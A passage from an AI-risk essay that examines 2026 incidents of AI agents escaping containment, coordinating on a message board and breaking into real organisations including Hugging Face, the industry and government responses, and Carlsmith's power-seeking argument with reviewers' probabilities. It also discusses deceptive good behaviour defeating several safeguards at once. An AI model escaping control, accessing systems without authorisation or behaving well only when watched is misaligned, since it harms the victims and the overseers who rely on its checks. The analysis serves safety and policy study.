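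After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months, and Boeing couldn't decide by itself when it would fly again. OpenAI's pause was much shorter, which isn't surprising because its incidents killed nobody. The bigger concern is that nobody independent of OpenAI decided when the pause would end.

### Closing holes and changing agents

The agents used different weaknesses in July and September, so fixing the first weakness could have prevented the second incident only if it had also made models less inclined to look for ways out.

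OpenAI did make some progress. It says it now has stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development, and it noticed the September incident much sooner than it had noticed the agents' message board. But most of what it reported about the second pause concerned better barriers, monitoring and shutdown systems, which could prevent a great deal of harm without changing what agents try to do.

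Finding the cause is hard partly because AI systems can behave differently in similar situations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an account of a US government workshop, says this makes incidents hard to reproduce. Anthropic's review found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500. If each run independently had this chance of unauthorised access, an investigator would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

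Checking a fix would take the same number of runs. If the problem still occurred at the old rate, 70,000 runs would have a 95% chance of revealing it, so finding no incidents would be good evidence of improvement. Investigators could save a lot of work by recreating the environment where the problem occurred, because an agent can misbehave much more often in one faulty test environment than in others. But if the agent recognises the test, even a very large number of clean runs may be weak evidence that the fix worked.

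Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which has at least helped them discover problems. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had broken into companies after getting internet access by mistake. Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious warning now reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Sharing a fix only helps if people install it. While OpenAI was testing its defences, it found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous. But they hadn't released a new version, so users still had the flaw months later.

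Nvidia responded to the Hugging Face attack by launching an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop and share safeguards. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, this was mostly an attempt to lobby for open-source models. The alliance could still spread useful tools, but a safeguard that works for one company's software may not prevent another company's model from learning to cheat.

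### What governments did

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, guidance for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because an executive order requires federal agencies to do so. It defines a *control incident* as significant behaviour that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to carry out, and that breaks the operator's limits on the agent's task or undermines human oversight.

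The Hugging Face attack clearly fits this definition. Anthropic's incidents fit less clearly, because the models had instructions to hack a simulated target and attacked real organisations by mistake. They probably still count, since the real organisations were outside the intended task. The definition might miss an agent that gained power gradually by persuading people to approve one reasonable request after another.

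The voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten practices, including limiting what agents can access and assuming that they will frequently find weaknesses. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should also plan how to shut agents down, preserve evidence and check their safeguards before restarting the agents. They should report both control incidents and near-misses.

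The ten practices cover detecting, stopping, investigating and reporting an incident fairly well. But the recovery practice's title refers to verifying and strengthening containment, and none of the ten titles mentions changing an agent's objectives. A company could follow all ten practices and still have an agent that looks for ways to escape containment.

The guidance is also voluntary. It recommends outside auditors, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that a company should start or resume training when its own leadership is satisfied with the risk. OpenAI had already done roughly that. In December, Parnes argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that the guidance left victims dangerously exposed.

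The White House accord of 29 September is broader but no more enforceable. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord morally binding. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a wider dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Axios reported that the announcement followed a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The channel could help governments spread a warning quickly, but they can't share anything that companies haven't told them.

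The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, has stronger powers to obtain information. Reuters reported on 30 September that the FTC had opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. But Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it wasn't simply a response to that warning.

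None of these measures created a new legal duty for AI developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does impose duties on developers of advanced models, but the state finalised it by April 2026, so it wasn't a response to July's incidents. It's too early to conclude that legislators have ignored the warning, because a few months is little time to write and pass a law.

Binding rules had some support. O'Flaherty reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would welcome safety requirements, and that a UK parliamentary committee called for an independent AI regulator. Meanwhile, the US government had spent much of the previous two years removing rules it considered barriers to innovation.

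Some opponents of stronger measures have serious reasons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues for making society more resilient instead of restricting what companies can release. According to Downes, who disagrees with the essay, one of its objections is that such restrictions respond to expected harm, not harm that has already happened. This objection is weaker against rules for containing agents, because agents have broken into real companies, but it still applies to a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built.

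Voluntary measures also make it hard for outsiders to judge whether companies have corrected a problem. In *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, Csernatoni (2026) complains that institutions investigate only after the fact, and only as far as AI companies choose to share their data. She worries that the industry's promises to slow down could become "performative restraint".

### Keeping up with new models

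The responses took between days and months, while companies kept releasing more capable models. Times in the table run from 16 July, when Hugging Face made the attack public. The release dates for Anthropic's models come from 9to5Mac and Reuters.

| Date in 2026 | Days after 16 July | Response or release |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | 33 | OpenAI announces its first training pause |
| 1 September | 47 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
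| 3 September | 49 | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | 68 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 25 September | 71 | The US announces its AI channel with China |
| 29 September | 75 | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 1 October | 77 | OpenAI resumes training after its second pause |
| 16 October | 92 | US agencies publish their guidance |
| 17 November | 124 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

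OpenAI and Anthropic had released three major models before the US government announced the first of these measures. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, about 15% of the time between its releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The pause may have delayed some work, but it didn't stop the company from releasing another leading model that autumn.

METR's estimates give a rough idea of how much AI agents could improve during such delays. Between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, the length of task that agents can complete doubled every four and a half months. At that rate, it would grow by about 60% in the three months it took to publish the guidance. A law that takes a year would apply to agents that can complete tasks six times as long, and one that takes two years to agents that can complete tasks 40 times as long.

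Longer tasks don't necessarily make agents more dangerous, and the trend may not continue. A rule can also work on systems built after it was written. A requirement to report control incidents, for example, would apply to a model released next year just as well as to GPT-6 Astra. A rule that names a particular test or safeguard would probably go out of date much sooner.

Governments can also start working on a problem before an incident happens. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the October guidance built on a workshop in May and carried out a recommendation from July 2025. The agencies were able to publish it three months after the attack partly because they had already been working on the problem. Similarly, Germany's earlier phase-out law probably helped it act quickly after Fukushima.

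Yudkowsky and Soares say people must prepare now to make use of warning shots. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with them about most of the danger, but also support early warning systems, reporting requirements and protection for whistleblowers. Preparations in 2026 obviously lacked an agreed rule on who decides when a company can restart training after a serious incident. Governments could settle that before the next incident without first agreeing on how likely an AI takeover is.

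## How much does each consideration change estimates of the risk?

People who have closely studied Carlsmith's argument disagree widely about how likely an AI takeover is. Open Philanthropy invited reviews of his report, and Carlsmith published twelve of them with the reviewers' probabilities. Their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 range from about one in five million to more than 75%. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5%.

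### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that takes the earlier premises as given. The table shows how the total falls as the premises accumulate.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% | Progress may be too slow |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Specialised or modular systems may do the work |
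| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 40% | 20.8% | Training against visible power-seeking may work well |
| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Warnings, limits on the systems and developer caution |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | People may respond in time |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The future might still be good |

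The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit the premises, such as a takeover by a system that escaped before anyone wanted to release it.

He is least sure how to think about the third premise. He expects it to be very hard to build a useful planner that would never seek power. But a developer only needs one that doesn't seek power in the situations it meets, and he thinks strong training against visible power-seeking might help a lot with that. He also sees deception as a fairly specific behaviour, since the system has to care about being released, gain enough from it, and fool people who are looking for deception.

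Carlsmith thinks that if the first three premises are true, less responsible developers will probably cause a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. But damage on that scale is still far from the end of human control, so he gives the fifth premise only 40%.

Halving any one of Carlsmith's six probabilities halves their product, to about 2.6%, so the best reply is the one that reduces its premise's probability by the largest proportion. The effect of raising a probability depends on its starting value, because it can't go above 100%. If the second premise were certain, the product would rise only to 6.4%, but if the third were certain, it would rise to 12.8%. Evidence that specialised systems can't replace agents therefore adds little to Carlsmith's estimate, while evidence that they can might remove most of it.

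Carlsmith's 5% estimate already accounts for these replies, so subtracting something for each one would count them twice. His 20% doubt about the second premise comes mainly from the possibility that modular and specialised systems will be enough. His reasons for doubting the fourth include short time horizons, limited capabilities, warning shots and the harm a disaster would do to developers. A reply should lower his estimate only if it works better than he assumed in 2021.

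In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note doesn't give a new probability for each premise, but raising only the fifth premise's probability, from 40% to 80%, would bring the product to 10.3%. He also tried optimistic and pessimistic values for all the premises, which gave totals from 1% or less to about 40%.

### Where the reviewers disagree

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) thinks people will correct misaligned systems much more easily than Carlsmith expects. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares expects useful warnings to be rare and people to waste any they get. Thorstad and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team also reviewed Carlsmith's report.

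Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later collected estimates from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Their combined estimates from May 2023 appear in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| | Strong incentives | Over $1 trillion of damage | Humanity loses power | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
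| Carlsmith, 2021 | 80% | 65% | 40% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 80% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Soares | 100% | 95% | 95% | more than 77% |
| Thorstad | 20% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous engineer | 50% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 90% | 25% | 5% | 1% |

Thorstad is the only one in the table who thinks strong incentives are unlikely. Putting his 20% into Carlsmith's calculation would cut the product to 1.3%. Most of the remaining gap between their estimates comes from Thorstad's 0.1% for the third premise and 0.5% for the fifth.

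The engineer gives serious damage a very low probability because the engineer expects warnings, and the response to them, to work before the damage reaches a trillion dollars. If the damage does reach that level, both have already failed, so the engineer gives disempowerment a very high probability from there. Carlsmith expects more of the correction to come later. Multiplying the two columns together therefore gives a fairer comparison, with 9% for the engineer and 26% for Carlsmith.

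The superforecasters give the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith does, at 80%, 90% and 58%. Their chance that all three are true is therefore 42%, twice his. Their chance of a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 is close to his, at about 10% against 13.5%. The big difference is in the chance that the damage would grow into permanent disempowerment, which they put at 5% and he puts at 40%.

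This counts against the idea that companies won't want dangerous agents, and in favour of the idea that problems will be corrected. But Carlsmith hasn't moved his estimate far towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments mostly didn't persuade him, he isn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. These are reasonable points, but the superforecasters' 1% estimate is harder to dismiss because they accept the early premises than it would be if they had never taken the problem seriously.

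### Would other powerful actors hold a misaligned system in check?

Aschenbrenner sees human society as a collection of badly behaved agents who restrain one another. Amazon has a lot of power and doesn't share all of humanity's goals, but laws and competitors more or less keep it useful. China has 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, but other countries keep it in check. He expects similar restraints on a misaligned AI system. It would face rival countries' military AI and narrow systems built for cyber defence, and governments could cut off its supply of computer chips or bomb its data centres.

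He also thinks a takeover might not be so bad. People would fight hard against an obviously terrible system, so one they allowed to take over would probably have only slightly wrong goals, such as maximising GDP while neglecting opera. He therefore gives the sixth premise a 50% probability.

His overall estimate is about a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expects correction to be easier, which accounts for a factor of 2, and takeover to be milder, which accounts for a factor of 1.9. The largest factor, 2.6, comes from the lower probability he gives to APS systems arriving by 2070 (25%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%). With Carlsmith's timeline, his overall estimate would be about 1.3%.

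Carlsmith first replies to Aschenbrenner with an analogy to chimpanzees. No single human has taken over the world, and people constantly compete with each other, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to them. Similarly, powerful AI systems could hold each other in check while people lost control to all of them. Competition protects people only if they and the systems they can control remain strong enough to compete.

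The two also disagree about whether many systems would go wrong together. Aschenbrenner finds it implausible that the American and Chinese military systems would both fail in the same way. Carlsmith replies that the systems could easily have the same problem without cooperating, because there may be no known way to align them. Suppose ten developers each have a 50% chance of building a misaligned system. The chance that all ten do so is about 0.1% if the outcomes are independent, but 50% if they depend entirely on whether anyone has discovered a method that all ten can use.

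Carlsmith seems right about this, at least for systems built with similar training methods. But a misaligned system may still be useful against another one, and he agrees that bargaining among people and several moderately powerful systems would be safer than facing a united group. The Hugging Face attack partly supports both views. The agents cooperated, but nearly all of them ran on the same model, and the company's investigators could get help from another developer's model.

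Soares doubts correction for a different reason. He thinks few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. If AI ability improves in a similar way, systems might be dangerous but stoppable for only a weekend.

Carlsmith imagines an AI system that kills 50 million people before anyone gets it under control, and expects that this would lead to research bans and perhaps threats of war. Soares accepts that such an event might be enough to change people's minds, but doesn't expect one because it would require a system in that narrow range. So they disagree mainly about whether people would survive a disaster that large, and less about how people would react to it.

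### Why the replies can't simply be multiplied

Suppose someone thinks that specialised systems halve the probability of Carlsmith's second premise, short horizons halve that of the third, developer caution halves that of the fourth and correction halves that of the fifth. His risk estimate would fall from 5.1% to 0.3%. But this calculation counts his doubts twice, because his probabilities already reflect them, and it assumes that each consideration works equally well when the others have failed.

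A company might have two safeguards, tests before release and monitoring afterwards, that each fail 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases.

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, such as a system that behaves well whenever it expects people to notice. This cause is present in 15% of cases and defeats both safeguards. In the other 85%, each safeguard fails for its own reasons 17.6% of the time (0.15 ÷ 0.85), which keeps its overall failure rate at 30%. The chance that both fail is:

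0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176² ≈ 0.18

That is 18%, about twice the figure for independent safeguards. The difference gets much larger with more safeguards. Four independent safeguards would all fail 0.8% of the time. If the same cause could defeat all four, they would all fail about 15% of the time, and adding a fifth would hardly help.

Deceptive good behaviour could plausibly cause several safeguards to fail together, because it can get a system through its release tests, hide warning signs and make a bad fix look like a good one. It matters less for a protein predictor that has no plans it could conceal. Rapid progress can also weaken testing, correction and caps on ability at the same time.

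Of the considerations that weaken these replies, competition probably matters most, because it can affect all of them. A company that is losing to a rival may replace its narrow tools with an agent, train it on long-term outcomes, leave in the skills that customers want, release it early and restart training too soon after an incident. Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying the probabilities is legitimate. But the estimate for the fourth premise has to assume that the second and third are true. Competition may well be fierce in a world where they are, so developers there are likely to be less careful than average.

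### Do six premises make the answer too low?

Soares objects that Carlsmith's method tends to produce small numbers whatever the subject. Someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability of about 50%. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two. Soares saw a small effect of this kind in his own estimates, which came to 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

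The same method can also make survival look unlikely. Soares supposes that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes safety seriously. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He doesn't endorse those numbers, but they show how much the estimate can depend on whether survival or catastrophe is treated as the outcome that requires every condition to hold.

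Carlsmith replies that some claims do require many things to be true. For example, multiplying probabilities is the right way to assess a prediction that lightning will hit you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thinks the skill is in dividing an argument at its real uncertainties. In his report he also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%. This is only weak evidence against Soares, because Carlsmith says he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

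The superforecasters' estimates provide a better test. Multiplying their medians for the six premises gives 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%, five times as high. Soares would predict a gap in this direction. Some of the gap may be a statistical artefact, because the product of several medians generally isn't the median of each person's product.

The objection seems strong enough that nobody should treat an estimate of 5% as much better than one of 10%. The separate probabilities are still useful for comparing people who answered the same questions. For example, the superforecasters and Thorstad both reach low totals but disagree completely about incentives.

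### Estimates made before the evidence

All of these estimates date from 2021 to 2023, before companies were selling the agents of 2026. The most obvious change would be to the probabilities of the first two premises. Raising each to 95% and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers would give 8.9%. Even certainty about both would give only 9.9%, so a much higher or lower estimate would require different probabilities for the premises about alignment, damage or correction.

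New evidence may not bring the two sides together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compared forecasters concerned about AI with sceptical ones to find which questions would most change each group's mind. The concerned group's questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. The Hugging Face attack is closer to the kind of evidence that would change the sceptics' minds, though the agents' narrow aims make it an imperfect demonstration. Concerned forecasters already expected incidents like this, and would probably learn more from whether OpenAI's changes to its training work.
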